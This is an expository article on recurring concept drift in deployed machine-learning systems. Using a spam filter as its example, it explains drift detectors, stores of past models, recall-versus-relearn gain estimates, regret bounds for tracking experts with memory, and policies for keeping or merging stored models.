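# Recurring concept drift and the reuse of past models in deployed AI systems

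## What recurring drift is and how systems usually respond to change

Recurring concept drift occurs when the conditions a machine-learning system works under change back to ones it has met before. For example, in spring, nearly all the invoices that a spam filter's users receive from unknown senders might be fraudulent. By summer the spammers have switched to prize links, and many new suppliers are writing for the first time, so an invoice from an unknown sender is now nearly always genuine. The filter is retrained on summer mail and learns to let invoices through. When the spammers go back to fake invoices in autumn, the filter no longer has the rule it learned in spring for catching them.

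*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sequence of campaign A, campaign B and then A again to introduce a choice for the filter's designers. The filter can recall, which means putting something kept from A's first appearance back into use, or relearn, which means learning A again from new labelled mail as if it had never occurred. Recall needs a store of past models, or of the data and settings that reproduce them. Most deployed systems have no such store, and their designers have chosen relearning without considering the alternative.

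In this field, a concept is the relation between inputs and correct outputs during a period of time. It is written P(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer given the input x. If x is an invoice from an unknown sender, P(spam|x) might be 0.95 in spring, 0.05 in summer and 0.95 again in autumn. Concept drift is a change in this relation while the system is in use. A change in the inputs alone is not concept drift. When more newsletters arrive in December, P(x) changes, but newsletters are as likely to be legitimate as they were in November, so the old rule still works.

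Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call the first kind of change real drift and the second virtual drift. They illustrate the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment. If the portal's editor changes, the writing style changes too, but articles on dwelling houses stay relevant. Once the reader has bought a house and starts planning a holiday, those articles become irrelevant and articles on holiday homes become relevant. The articles themselves may not have changed, in which case a monitor that compares this month's inputs with last month's would detect nothing, and only feedback on the predictions would reveal the change.

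Virtual drift can be harmful, though. *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (Widmer and Kubat, 1993) used the term for apparent changes that arise in the model rather than in the world, for instance because the training examples arrived in a skewed order or the model lacks a relevant feature. A filter whose training data included only three newsletters may well misjudge the three thousand that arrive in December, even though the correct rule for classifying them hasn't changed.

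Papers use the term "concept drift" loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts any change in the joint distribution P(X, y), so December's newsletters would qualify. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) also defines drift on the joint distribution. A claim that a method "handles drift" can therefore refer to any change in the joint distribution or only to a change in P(y|x). The narrower sense matters most for reusing old models, because a change in P(y|x) makes a good model wrong and a reversal of that change makes it right again.

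### When a concept counts as having returned

Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, treat the data stream as a series of distributions D₁, D₂, …, D_N. Drift occurs between stretch j and stretch j+1 when P_j(y|X) ≠ P_{j+1}(y|X). The drift is recurrent if D_{j+1} = D_{j−k}, meaning the new distribution equals one from k steps before the stretch that has just ended. For the spam filter, D₁ is campaign A, D₂ is campaign B, and D₃ = D₁, so k is 1. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025), a paper on forecasting, expresses the same idea using the active concept C(t) at three successive times. It requires that C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂), where the inequality rules out a campaign that never stopped.

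Exact equality between distributions is too strict a requirement for a real stream. We can observe only samples from the distributions. D also covers the inputs as well as the labels, so if campaign A comes back in a month when more newsletters arrive, D₃ differs from D₁ even though every message has the same correct label as before.

Wu and colleagues give a definition of recurring drift that an engineer can apply. They work with tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained networks that classify a new table row using a set of labelled rows supplied with it, called the context. Changing the context changes the predictions without any retraining. Let P be an old stretch of the stream and Q the new one. The recall regret D_T(Q | P) is the model's error rate on Q with context from P, minus its error rate on Q with context from Q. The drift into Q is recurring if the recall regret is at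 most a tolerance δ for at least one earlier stretch. Their method sets δ at 0.02 when deciding whether a new segment belongs with a stored one.

Suppose the filter mislabels 3% of autumn mail when it uses the spring context and 2% when it uses a context of autumn mail. The extra error is one percentage point, which is within the tolerance, so the autumn campaign counts as a return of campaign A. If the spring context had produced 9% errors, the autumn campaign would count as new, even if the spammers had meant to repeat campaign A.

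Whether drift counts as recurring in this sense depends on the model and the tolerance, which is appropriate for deciding whether to reuse something. The definition measures extra error, not total error. If a model gets 30% of autumn mail wrong under either context, its recall regret is zero, so the drift counts as recurring even though the stored context performs badly. The measure is also an average, so two concepts that disagree on only 1% of messages fall within a tolerance of 2%, even if all of those messages are fraudulent payment requests.

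### Patterns of return

Gunasekara and colleagues classify recurrences by their timing and by how one concept replaces another. They add two cases in which the returning concept differs slightly from the earlier one. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to the spam filter.

| Aspect | Pattern | What happens | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Periodic | Concepts return at regular intervals | A runs every spring, B every summer |
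| Timing | Semi-periodic | Some concepts keep a schedule, others do not | A runs every spring, B at any time |
| Timing | Random | No concept keeps a schedule | The spammers resume A when it suits them |
| Transition | Abrupt | One concept replaces another within a short period | A's rule applies from one day to the next |
| Transition | Gradual | Cases of both concepts arrive mixed until one prevails | For two weeks some invoices follow A's rule and some B's |
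| Transition | Incremental | The relation moves slowly through intermediate stages | Invoices become a little more suspect each week |
| Content | Partial | Only part of the old concept returns | A comes back for foreign invoices only |
| Content | Evolving | The concept changes a little at each return | Each spring A's rule has a few more exceptions |

A system can use a calendar to anticipate the return of a periodic concept, but not a random one. The type of transition affects what the system can safely keep, because during a gradual change the recent mail contains examples of two conflicting rules, and a model trained on that mail learns both. If a concept evolves, a stored model stays useful only for a limited time. Gama and colleagues also warn against mistaking an outlier for the start of a drift, since a single odd case calls for no adaptation. They observe that many methods assume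 drifts are sudden and never recur, while real streams often mix several types.

In buildings, the energy-use data itself can return to an earlier state. Gunasekara and colleagues cite work on predicting electricity use by heating, ventilation and air conditioning, where the seasons and human activity cause earlier relationships in the data to recur. They also describe a sensor that detects species whose activity varies with the time of day. Models built for each species identified them better than one general model did.

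Users are a second source of recurring drift. In Gama and colleagues' account, the reader of property news changes interests gradually, still going back to dwelling houses for a while after turning to holiday homes. If he decides to move again some years later, the first concept recurs in full. Attackers are a third source, as in the spam campaign. They can choose when to return, and they have a reason to do so once the defence has dropped its old rule.

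### Late answers and how to score a moving system

Gama and colleagues describe an adaptive system as one that repeats three steps. It predicts the output for a new case, compares the prediction with the correct answer once that is known, and updates the model. The time between the first two steps is the label delay. For a spam filter, the delay may last until a user presses the junk button, and some users never press it.

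When labels arrive late, a system that relies on them to detect change cannot respond as soon as A returns. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the data come in batches, and the labels for each batch arrive one batch late. When a concept returns, the system has to predict the whole first batch before it has any labels that could be used to detect the change, whether or not it stores past models. To respond sooner, it must recognise the change from the inputs or expect it from the calendar.

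The usual way to score such systems is prequential evaluation, also known as test-then-train. As Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023) describe it in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*, the model predicts each case on arrival, the evaluator scores the prediction when the correct answer comes in, and only then may the model learn from the case. This order ensures that the evaluator never scores the model on answers it already has. The conventional alternative, a holdout test, reserves a fixed set of data that the model never trains on. Prequential evaluation uses every case for both testing and training, and it produces a record of the error over time.

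Accuracy over time is more informative than average accuracy. For example, a mail filter might be 99% accurate except in the first batch after an old campaign returns, when its accuracy drops to 30%. With twenty returns in a thousand batches, its overall accuracy is still about 97.6%. Someone who sees only that average would not know that the filter misclassifies most of the mail in the first batch after each return.

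### The standard responses, and what each loses when A returns

The simplest response is to freeze the model, leaving it as its developers trained it. If they trained the filter on spring mail, it misfiles invoices all summer but works again in autumn, when campaign A returns. On the day of the return, it can outperform systems that adapted to campaign B. It would have no such advantage if its training data came from before campaign A.

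Scheduled retraining replaces the model at fixed intervals, such as every month. If A returns the day after the model is retrained on summer mail, the filter applies B's rule for the rest of the month. Training on all the mail since January does not solve this, because the same kind of message has opposite labels in spring and summer. Wu and colleagues study an idealised case with two deterministic concepts and the same inputs under both. They show that when a context mixes the two concepts, the predictions follow the rule of whichever concept has more rows. After a long summer, B has more rows, so the filter would still apply B's rule.

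A system can retrain when a drift detector finds evidence of change. A drift detector is a statistical test that raises an alarm when the model's errors or inputs change. One of the most widely cited is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors the model's overall error rate from a fixed starting point up to the latest case. According to Lu and colleagues, DDM has two thresholds. When the rise in errors reaches the warning level, the system starts training a new model while the old one continues to make predictions. When the rise reaches the drift level, the new model replaces the old one.

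Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced the drift detector ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as a record of right and wrong predictions, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. It shrinks the window when it finds change, so the user does not have to guess how fast conditions will change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

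Neither detector can recognize that an earlier pattern has returned. Each detects only that current data differ from the recent past, and the system usually responds by discarding its model and training a new one. When campaign B set off the alarm in summer, the system discarded the model that would have caught A's invoices in autumn. In autumn, the alarm went off again only after enough errors had accumulated, and the filter had to relearn A from scratch.

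A sliding window trains or conditions the model on only the most recent cases. Widmer and Kubat point out that a narrow window drops relevant cases too early and a wide one keeps outdated cases too long. When A returns after a summer longer than the window, every case in the window comes from B, so the filter applies the opposite of the right rule for invoices until enough autumn mail has replaced the summer mail.

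Some systems have no window and instead update the model slightly on every labelled case. This suits slow change, but each adjustment towards B can overwrite what the model had learned from A, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues write that relearning then takes extra computation, and that predictions are worse for as long as the model lags behind the stream.

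Weighted ensembles come closest to having a memory. Learn++.NSE, a method that Gunasekara and colleagues describe, trains a new classifier on every batch and combines all of them by a weighted vote. When A returns, the classifiers from spring should do well again and their weights should rise, but they will be gone if the operator saves memory by deleting the oldest members. The way the weights are computed also matters, because a weight based on a long record of past losses still reflects the summer. Wu and colleagues note this problem and therefore weight their stored contexts by the last labelled batch alone.

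The same researchers measured how accurate two of these responses were over the first five batches after a concept disappeared and returned, using three artificial data streams. A model conditioned on a sliding window scored between 17% and 51%. Most of that range is worse than random guessing on a balanced two-class task, which happens when a model confidently applies the wrong rule. A system that emptied its window whenever DDM raised an alarm reached 81 to 88%. The model scored at least 99% when its context was the old rows of the returned concept.

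The 99% figure is an upper reference, not the result of a working system, because the experimenters told the model which old rows to use. The gap between 85% and 99% is also a poor guide to other applications, because how much recall helps depends largely on how quickly a concept can be relearned. These concepts took about 200 rows (two batches) to relearn, while others in the same study took more than 1,000.

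### FLORA3, an early system with a store

The idea of keeping old concepts goes back to the early 1990s. Widmer and Kubat had built FLORA2, a learner with an adjustable window size. Like most of the responses above, it needed on average the same number of examples to relearn a context, however often that context had already come back. To fix this, they introduced FLORA3 in 1993 and presented it more fully in a journal article, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996).

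They reasoned that many domains have a finite number of hidden contexts, which are circumstances that determine the right answer but are not among the inputs. For example, there are four seasons, and a robot may work in a handful of rooms. One of their cases was a system that moved work between computers in a cluster. The correct definition of an overloaded machine depended on the mix of disk, processor and memory demands. Similar mixes could recur, but the system had access only to queue lengths.

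FLORA3 describes a concept by simple rules, such as "small and red", and tracks how accurate and compact the current rules are. While the rules look stable, it saves a copy in the store unless an identical set is already there. If accuracy falls or the rules become unwieldy, it treats this as a sign of drift, cuts the window by 20% and searches the store for the description that best matches the remaining examples. It then refits that description to those examples and adopts the result if it is more concise than the current rules. The refitting is included because Widmer and Kubat expected a returning concept to resemble its earlier form but not match it exactly, and they gave fashion as the prime example.

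The test of FLORA3's store of old descriptions used three artificial concepts, presented in the order 1-2-3 three times, with 40 training examples for each appearance and results averaged over ten runs. Concept 1 first returned in the fourth period, and from then on FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost all cases. FLORA3 had done worse in the third period, when concept 3 was new, because it sometimes reinstated an old description that did not fit. The store usually held between four and seven descriptions and never settled on three, because the program had no way to determine how many contexts there were. A single mislabelled example was also enough to remove an otherwise good rule from the current description, and the program could treat the resulting instability as a change of context.

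## Deciding whether a store of past models will pay

FLORA3's store helped when an old concept came back and did some harm when a new one arrived. A store is therefore worth building only if a system's old conditions return and the system would relearn them slowly. An engineer can check both on old labelled data before building anything, then compare the likely gain with the cost of running the store.

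### Checking that conditions return

To check whether storing past models would help, an engineer needs labelled data from several past periods. The engineer trains one model on each period, scores it on every other period, and looks for old models that beat the latest one. Wu and colleagues define recall regret as the extra error from using an old context instead of a current one. This check applies that idea to ordinary trained models.

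In this invented example for the spam filter, each row is a model, each column is a period of mail, and each cell gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model trained on | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Next spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 97 | 60 | 95 | 81 | 62 |
| Summer | 61 | 96 | 62 | 79 | 94 |
| Autumn | 95 | 63 | 97 | 82 | 61 |
| Winter | 80 | 78 | 79 | 96 | 77 |
| Next spring | 62 | 94 | 64 | 80 | 96 |

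Reading down a column compares the models on the same mail. When autumn began, the latest model was the one from summer, which gets only 62% of autumn mail right. The spring model gets 95%, which is 33 points better and only two points short of a model trained on autumn mail itself. The last column shows the same pattern, with the summer model at 94% and the winter model at 77%. In winter, no earlier model beats the autumn model's 82%, but a model trained on winter mail reaches 96%, so winter brought a new concept and a store would not have helped. Two of the four changes in this table were therefore returns to an earlier concept. If no column contained an old model that clearly beat the latest one, the engineer could decide at this point not to build a store.

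A live system could have made only the choices in the cells above the diagonal, where the model is older than the mail. The cells below the diagonal are still useful as a cross-check. If the spring model worked on autumn mail but the autumn model failed on spring mail, then probably only part of the spring campaign had come back.

The scores on the diagonal must come from mail that the model did not train on, or they will be too high and every old model will look worse than it is. For this reason, Wu and colleagues split each segment in half and score each half with a model trained only on the other. Each period should also supply the same number of training cases, because otherwise a model may score higher only because it had more data. Small differences in accuracy mean little, since an accuracy of 95% on 1,000 scored messages has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

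Wu and colleagues tested recall regret on 144 pairs of segments from artificial streams, and it almost perfectly separated the pairs that shared a concept from those that did not. The test was easy, though, because any two concepts in those streams differed in their labels for roughly a quarter of the inputs or more. Two fraud campaigns might differ on only one message in a hundred.

Comparing the inputs of different periods needs no labels and can help in choosing which old models to try, but it can't replace the scoring, because it takes labelled cases to confirm that a model fits. Periods with similar inputs can have different concepts, as in the example of the reader of property news. In the artificial streams just mentioned, every concept has exactly the same distribution of inputs and only the labels change. Someone who compared only inputs would conclude that all the periods were alike,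 and might then recall a model that gives the wrong answer to most cases.

### Estimating the gain from learning curves

Whether a returning concept is worth storing depends on how slowly the system would relearn it, and Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that quantifies this. The calculation uses the concept's learning curve, a(n), the accuracy a model reaches after training on n labelled cases of that concept.

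Suppose a concept comes back for a visit of J batches, each containing B cases, and that the labels for a batch arrive just before the next batch. One system relearns the concept from scratch, starting exactly when the visit begins. The other also has a stored model trained on s cases from earlier visits. The theorem gives the second system's advantage in accuracy, averaged over the whole visit:

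gain = (1/J) × [sum over j = 1, …, J−1 of max(0, a(s) − a(jB))] + ζ, where ζ lies between −1/J and 1/J.

After j batches, the relearning system has jB labelled cases, so its accuracy on the next batch is a(jB). The system with the store uses the stored model or the newly trained one, whichever did better on the last labelled batch, so its accuracy is the larger of a(s) and a(jB). The difference in accuracy between the two systems is a(s) − a(jB) while the stored model is ahead and zero afterwards. On a graph, the sum of these differences is the area between the stored model's flat line and the relearning curve below it. The remaining term, ζ, covers the first batch, which both systems must predict before they have any labels from the visit.

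For example, suppose messages come in batches of 100, a visit lasts 500 messages, and a stored model is 90% accurate because it learned from 1,000 messages over two earlier visits.

| Batch of the visit | Labelled messages so far | Relearning accuracy | Stored accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | counted in ζ |
| 2 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
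| 4 | 300 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The differences add up to 0.68. Dividing by the five batches gives 0.136, so recall gains an average of about 13.6 points over the visit, before accounting for the first-batch term.

That term can be large in a short visit, in principle up to 20 points in either direction with five batches. Suppose the relearning system has emptied its memory and gets 50% of the first batch right by guessing. If the system with the store is still following campaign B's rule and gets 30% right, the term is −0.20/5, or −4 points, and the gain falls to 9.6 points. If the engineer knows from the calendar that campaign A is due and loads its model beforehand, the system with the store gets 90% right and the term becomes +8 points.

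The gain also depends on how much data the stored model has learned from. On the first return, it has learned from only one earlier visit, which is 500 messages. If the curve is at 0.87 after 500 messages, the gain is 11.2 points.

Now suppose the visit lasts for 2,000 messages, and the relearning curve continues to 0.87 after 500 cases, 0.89 after 600 and 0.90 from 700 onwards. The differences now add up to 0.72 over 20 batches, so the average gain drops to 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues call this dilution. It can mislead someone who looks only at averages, because recall prevents 72 mistakes in the long visit, compared with 68 in the short one. A team that cares about the harm done each time a campaign returns should count mistakes avoided per return, while the average matters more to a team that reports accuracy over the year.

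The theorem depends on assumptions that real systems can easily break. One is that the stored context is pure, meaning that all its rows come from the concept in question. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption on eight artificial streams, storing the data in segments of 500 rows. When the segments lined up with the changes of concept, the system using stored contexts scored 3.09 points higher than one that empties its window whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. When they moved each change 200 rows into a segment, so that some segments mixed two concepts, it scored 3.67 points lower. Realigning the segments restored a lead of 3.01 points. The cross-period table has the same weakness. If a campaign starts in the middle of June, a model trained on all of June's mail learns a mixture of two rules and may hide the genuine return of an earlier concept.

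The theorem also assumes that the best candidate wins by a clear margin. The system weights each candidate by its log-loss on the last labelled batch. Log-loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the best of K candidates has a log-loss g nats below the runner-up's, the theorem requires (K−1)e^(−10g) to be smaller than the gap between the best candidate's two highest class probabilities, on every case it predicts. That gap cannot exceed 1, so with 15 candidates, the most the system runs, the margin must be more than about 0.26 nats. Wu and colleagues found a median margin of about 0.01 nats on real streams. The theorem therefore does not cover a typical real batch, although the choice between two candidates also matters less when their losses are that close.

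Wu and colleagues estimated a learning curve from 4,000 labelled rows of one concept, keeping the last 1,000 for testing. They drew three training sets at each of six sizes, from 50 to 2,000 rows, from the other 3,000 and averaged the accuracies for each size. An engineer can do the same with any past period that has enough labels.

They then compared predicted gains with observed ones on artificial streams, using six combinations of concept difficulty (three levels) and visit length (500 or 2,000 rows). In one test, the system knew exactly when concepts changed, which satisfied most of the theorem's conditions. The measured area was within 0.7 points of the prediction for all six combinations.

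The more realistic test used a system that was not given the times of concept changes, and learning curves the researchers had measured beforehand. The rank correlation between predicted and observed gains was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the predicted order of all six combinations was correct. For the hardest concepts and the shortest visits, the predicted gain was 10.4 points and the observed gain was 8.6. Using the number of rows actually stored, instead of assuming a full store at every return, lowered the prediction to 9.2 and removed about two-thirds of the overestimate. On fresh streams, the rank correlation for the complete version of their system, called MICE, was 0.83.

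The curves and the first set of test streams turned out to share some random data. The researchers disclosed this, measured the curves again on separate rows, and found the same rank correlations. They also tested streams from six standard artificial generators, whose concepts are quick to relearn. The formula predicted a gain of at most 0.4 points for these streams, and the observed gain was 0.1 points.

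This is good evidence for using learning curves to decide which concepts to store, and especially for leaving out those that are quick to relearn. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain, because six combinations are few for a correlation and nobody could repeat the comparison on the real streams, where the true concepts and their learning curves are unknown.

### Regret bounds for experts with memory

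The learning-curve estimate covers one return of one concept, while the theory of prediction with expert advice covers a whole history of switches. In each round, n experts make predictions, a learner combines them into one prediction, and then the correct answer arrives. An expert can be any predictor, such as a past version of the spam filter. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight.

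If the best sequence of experts switches k times, the usual guarantees imply that the learner incurs the full worst-case regret of finding a good expert at every switch, as *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) explains. Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could do better if the best sequence kept returning to a small pool of m experts. Bousquet and Warmuth gave the first efficient method for doing so in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (2002).

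The size of these guarantees corresponds to the length of the message needed to describe the best sequence of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 3 of which recur, and 50 switches. Naming one candidate out of 1,000 takes ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Without memory, the learner has to do this for each of the 51 stretches between switches, which takes 51 ln 1000, or about 352 nats. With memory, it identifies the 3 recurring candidates once and then only chooses among them at each switch, which takes 3 ln 1000 + 50 ln 3, or about 76 nats.

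The figure of 76 is slightly simplified. Bousquet and Warmuth count the possible pools as ln C(n, m), ignoring the order of the experts, and allow only m − 1 choices at a switch, since a switch must go to a different expert. Their formula gives ln C(1000, 3) + ln 3 + 50 ln 2, or about 55 nats.

Both figures leave out the part of the message that specifies when the switches happen. For k switches in T rounds, that part adds ln C(T−1, k) nats. With 50 switches in 10,000 rounds, it adds about 312 nats, several times the length needed to name the experts when the method has memory. Freund's own method would add this term only once, but it has to run a separate learner for every possible pool, and 1,000 candidates make about 166 million pools of three.

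Bousquet and Warmuth's method takes much less computation. The learner keeps a weight for each expert, lowers it when the expert does badly, and predicts with the weighted combination. Fixed-Share, an older method without memory, takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among all experts, so that none falls too low to recover. Bousquet and Warmuth instead distribute that fraction according to the weights of all earlier rounds. An expert that did well months ago therefore keeps more weight than one that never did, and recovers faster when its concept returns.

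The drawback is that the guarantee counts the timing of each switch twice. A decade later, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth explained why in *Putting Bayes to sleep*. They describe the best sequence as a team of specialists, each awake in some rounds and asleep in others. At every switch, one specialist falls asleep and another wakes up, and because they do so independently, the bound has to count both events. They also tightened the bound, but the double counting remained.

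Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, set these guarantees side by side. Putting the numbers of the example into their formulas, with 10,000 rounds and log-loss, gives these totals:

| Method | Memory | Guaranteed maximum regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-Share | No | 667 |
| Bousquet and Warmuth | Yes | 751 |
| Koolen and colleagues | Yes | 684 |
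| Freund's method, too slow to run | Yes | 367 |

So the reduction from 352 to 76 nats disappears from the guarantees of both practical methods in the table once those guarantees include the switch times. With more than about 1,400 candidates, however, Koolen and colleagues' bound is better than Fixed-Share's, because naming an expert from scratch takes more nats. Robinson and Herbster show that the older memory bounds are also much worse than Fixed-Share's when the pool is large compared with the number of switches. They prove a tighter bound that, under mild conditions on the number of candidates, is better than Fixed-Share's for every pool no larger than the number of switches. Their bound includes the extra timing term only when the learner returns to an expert it has used before.

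A guarantee is only an upper limit, so a method with a worse guarantee can still perform better. In Bousquet and Warmuth's experiments on artificial data with 20,000 experts, their method recovered faster than Fixed-Share whenever a good expert returned. In a test that cycled through ten good experts three times, it did slightly worse than Fixed-Share in the first cycle, when every good expert was new, and clearly better in the second.

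Their most useful experiment for this decision alternated periods of 200 rounds, when one expert was best, with periods of 50 rounds, when a second was best. Fixed-Share could not switch to the second expert within 50 rounds, and did worse overall than a learner that stayed with the first expert throughout. The method with memory also failed in the first few short periods, but each one left the second expert with a little more weight. After five short periods, it could switch in time. Memory can therefore matter most for conditions too brief to learn in a single occurrence, such as a three-day fraud campaign.

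The theory also assumes that the correct answer arrives after every round, so it ignores label delay. It normally takes the experts as given and leaves out the work of training them. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) extend it to experts that learn, and point out that the designer must then decide whether an expert should learn from all the data or only from the periods when it is in use. For a store of spam filters, the second option would keep campaign B's mail out of campaign A's model.

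Often the system has no list of candidates and has to find good settings for d continuous parameters. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) studies this case. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction and so have one clear minimum, a system that relearns after each switch already has regret that grows only with k. It gains nothing important from memory, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for concepts with flat learning curves.

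For a wider class, called exp-concave losses, memory could in principle help a great deal. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret would be md + k with ideal use of memory and dk with the best known efficient method. With 100 parameters (d), 3 recurring settings (m) and 50 switches (k), that is 350 against 5,000. But the method that achieves md + k needs computing time that grows exponentially with d. Assos and colleagues prove that no efficient method can match it, even with only two recurring settings, if a widely used conjecture about the hardness of finding hidden patterns in random hypergraphs is true. The proof concerns worst cases, so stores may still be useful in practice, but a low theoretical regret is no evidence that an efficient system can reach it.

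### Costs to set against the gain

Storage is usually the smallest burden. The store of Wu and colleagues holds at most 12 contexts of 1,000 rows each. Bousquet and Warmuth's method with the strongest guarantee keeps every past set of weights, which would be 10 million numbers for 1,000 experts after 10,000 rounds. They show that grouping old sets into blocks reduces this to 27 averages, or 27,000 numbers, with almost the same guarantee. A version that keeps a single running average needs 2,000 numbers and performed about as well in their experiments, despite a weaker guarantee.

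Running the stored models takes more computing time, since each has to make predictions before the system can compare them. Wu and colleagues' system took 1.07 seconds per batch, compared with 0.22 seconds for one sliding window of 1,000 rows. Upkeep also takes staff time. If engineers rename an input or change the definition of spam, they have to convert or delete every stored model that relies on the old version. They also need to keep checking that the old models still work, which they can do by adding a row and a column to the cross-period table after each period.

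The harm from wrong recalls is harder to estimate in advance. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a system tracks an average that jumps between a few recurring values. One example is demand on a cloud computing service as groups of customers connect and disconnect. If the system starts from scratch after each of k changes, its total error over T rounds grows as √(kT). If it always reuses the right data for each of m recurring values, the error grows as √(mT). With 50 changes among 3 values, perfect reuse would cut the error to roughly a quarter.

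A real system will sometimes reuse the wrong data. If a condition ends before the detector notices it, its observations are stored with another condition's data, and every later reuse of that data repeats the same bias. Gafni and colleagues find that total error is lowest at an intermediate amount of reuse, so their algorithm caps the total influence of each stored block. Its error is close to that of perfect reuse as long as the number of changes grows no faster than about √T. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve this when changes grow faster.

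An engineer can compare the errors that wrong recalls add with the errors that successful recalls prevent. In the worked example, a successful recall prevents 68 errors in a visit of 500 messages. If a wrong recall lasts for one batch of 100 and lowers accuracy from 60% to 30%, it adds 30 errors. One successful recall then outweighs two wrong ones, provided that all errors are equally serious. If the wrong model lets through fraudulent payment requests, while the errors that recall prevents are mostly misfiled newsletters, the store could do more harm than good even if it raises overall accuracy. The engineer should therefore weight each error by the harm it does, in this calculation and in the cross-period table.

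## Storing past models and recognising which one fits again

The estimates above assume that each entry in the store represents one concept and that the system finds the right entry soon after its concept returns. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the system saves, since it can recognise an old concept only from information it has saved.

### What to keep

The obvious thing to store is the trained model. It can make predictions as soon as the system loads it, and it usually takes up little space. But it accepts only the kind of input it was trained on, and if the system kept only the model, an engineer who later wants a different type of model has no old data to train it on.

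RCD (Recurring Concept Drifts) stores a sample of training data with each model. Gonçalves Júnior and Barros (2013), in *Speeding Up Statistical Tests to Detect Recurring Concept Drifts*, describe it as a framework that reuses classifiers trained on examples similar to the current data. RCD compares the stored samples with current data to find these classifiers, and engineers can also train new models on the samples. A drawback is that a spam filter using RCD has to store people's email.

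The tabular foundation model of Wu and colleagues never changes, so only the stored rows need to be kept. If the provider releases a better foundation model, the old rows should work with it too. The privacy problem is the same as RCD's, although deleting one customer's messages is simple, while removing their influence from a trained model generally means retraining it.

Summary statistics, such as the average of each input, take the least space and reveal the least about individuals. A system can use them to identify a concept but usually not to classify a message, so it stores them with a model.

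| Kept in the store | Cost | Personal data | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Little space; each test needs new labelled cases | None directly, though some models memorise examples | Immediate predictions, but only with the same inputs |
| Model and data sample | More space and slower comparisons | Yes | Comparing inputs without labels, and training new models |
| Labelled rows used as context | The model must process the rows to make predictions | Yes | Use with a newer foundation model, and deletion of single rows |
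| Summary statistics | Least space | Little, unless they describe very few people | Recognition only |

A system can also store a compressed model. In *Mining Recurrent Concepts in Data Streams using the Discrete Fourier Transform*, Sripirakas and Pears (2018) convert each decision tree into a list of coefficients. For a tree with yes-or-no inputs, the first coefficient is the tree's average output. In their example, a tree that outputs 1 for six of the eight possible sets of input values has a first coefficient of 3/4. The other coefficients measure how the output depends on single inputs, pairs of inputs, and larger combinations. They shrink exponentially as the combinations get larger, so the system keeps only the first coefficient and those for the smallest combinations, and classifies new cases directly from them.

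The compression also helps the system recognise a concept that returns slightly changed, because the changes tend to be mainly in the dropped coefficients. On one artificial stream with 10% noise, the compressed trees did better on 90 recurrences, and worse on 6, than a system that stored its trees whole. A designer should still check what the compression discards, because a rule that catches one rare fraud by combining five inputs may depend heavily on the dropped coefficients.

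### When to open, merge or delete an entry

The simplest policy is to save the current model whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. After campaign A has appeared ten times, the store would hold ten filters for it, each trained on about a tenth of its mail. A better policy is to compare each new model with the stored ones and add it only if it behaves differently from all of them.

Anderson, Koh and Dobbie's Concept Profiling Framework (CPF) compares the errors of two models on the same labelled cases. A case counts as agreement if both models get it right or both get it wrong. If the models agree on at least 95% of cases, CPF keeps the older one and deletes the newer one, on the grounds that the older one has usually learned from more data. The enhanced version, ECPF, keeps whichever model has the better overall accuracy.

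This test can mistake different models for duplicates when both are accurate. If two filters each get 98% of messages right, they agree on at least 96%, even if they never make the same mistake, and the system will delete one of them. If fraudulent payment requests make up 1% of mail, and one filter catches all of them while the other misses them all, the two still agree on 99% of messages if they otherwise behave identically. A designer who cares about such cases should require agreement within each class of message as well as overall. In tasks with more than two classes, the test also treats two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, which Anderson and colleagues list as something to improve.

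In *Recurrent drifts*, Abad and Menasalvas combine the agreement between two models with the difference in how many cases each was trained on. A model trained on 200 messages may agree with one trained on 20,000 only because neither has yet been trained on the cases that would separate them. Wu and colleagues merge a new segment into a stored context when the recall regret is within their tolerance of 0.02.

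Merging too readily produces entries that mix two concepts. Such an entry makes wrong predictions, as the shifted segments in the last section showed, and is also hard to recognise. If the system describes an entry by averages, the average of campaigns A and B may resemble neither. A single wrong recall can also produce a mixed entry. If the system recalls A's model during campaign B and keeps training it, A's entry learns B's rule, and the system is then less likely to find it when A returns. CPF has this problem because it trains the stored model itself, whereas ECPF trains a copy.

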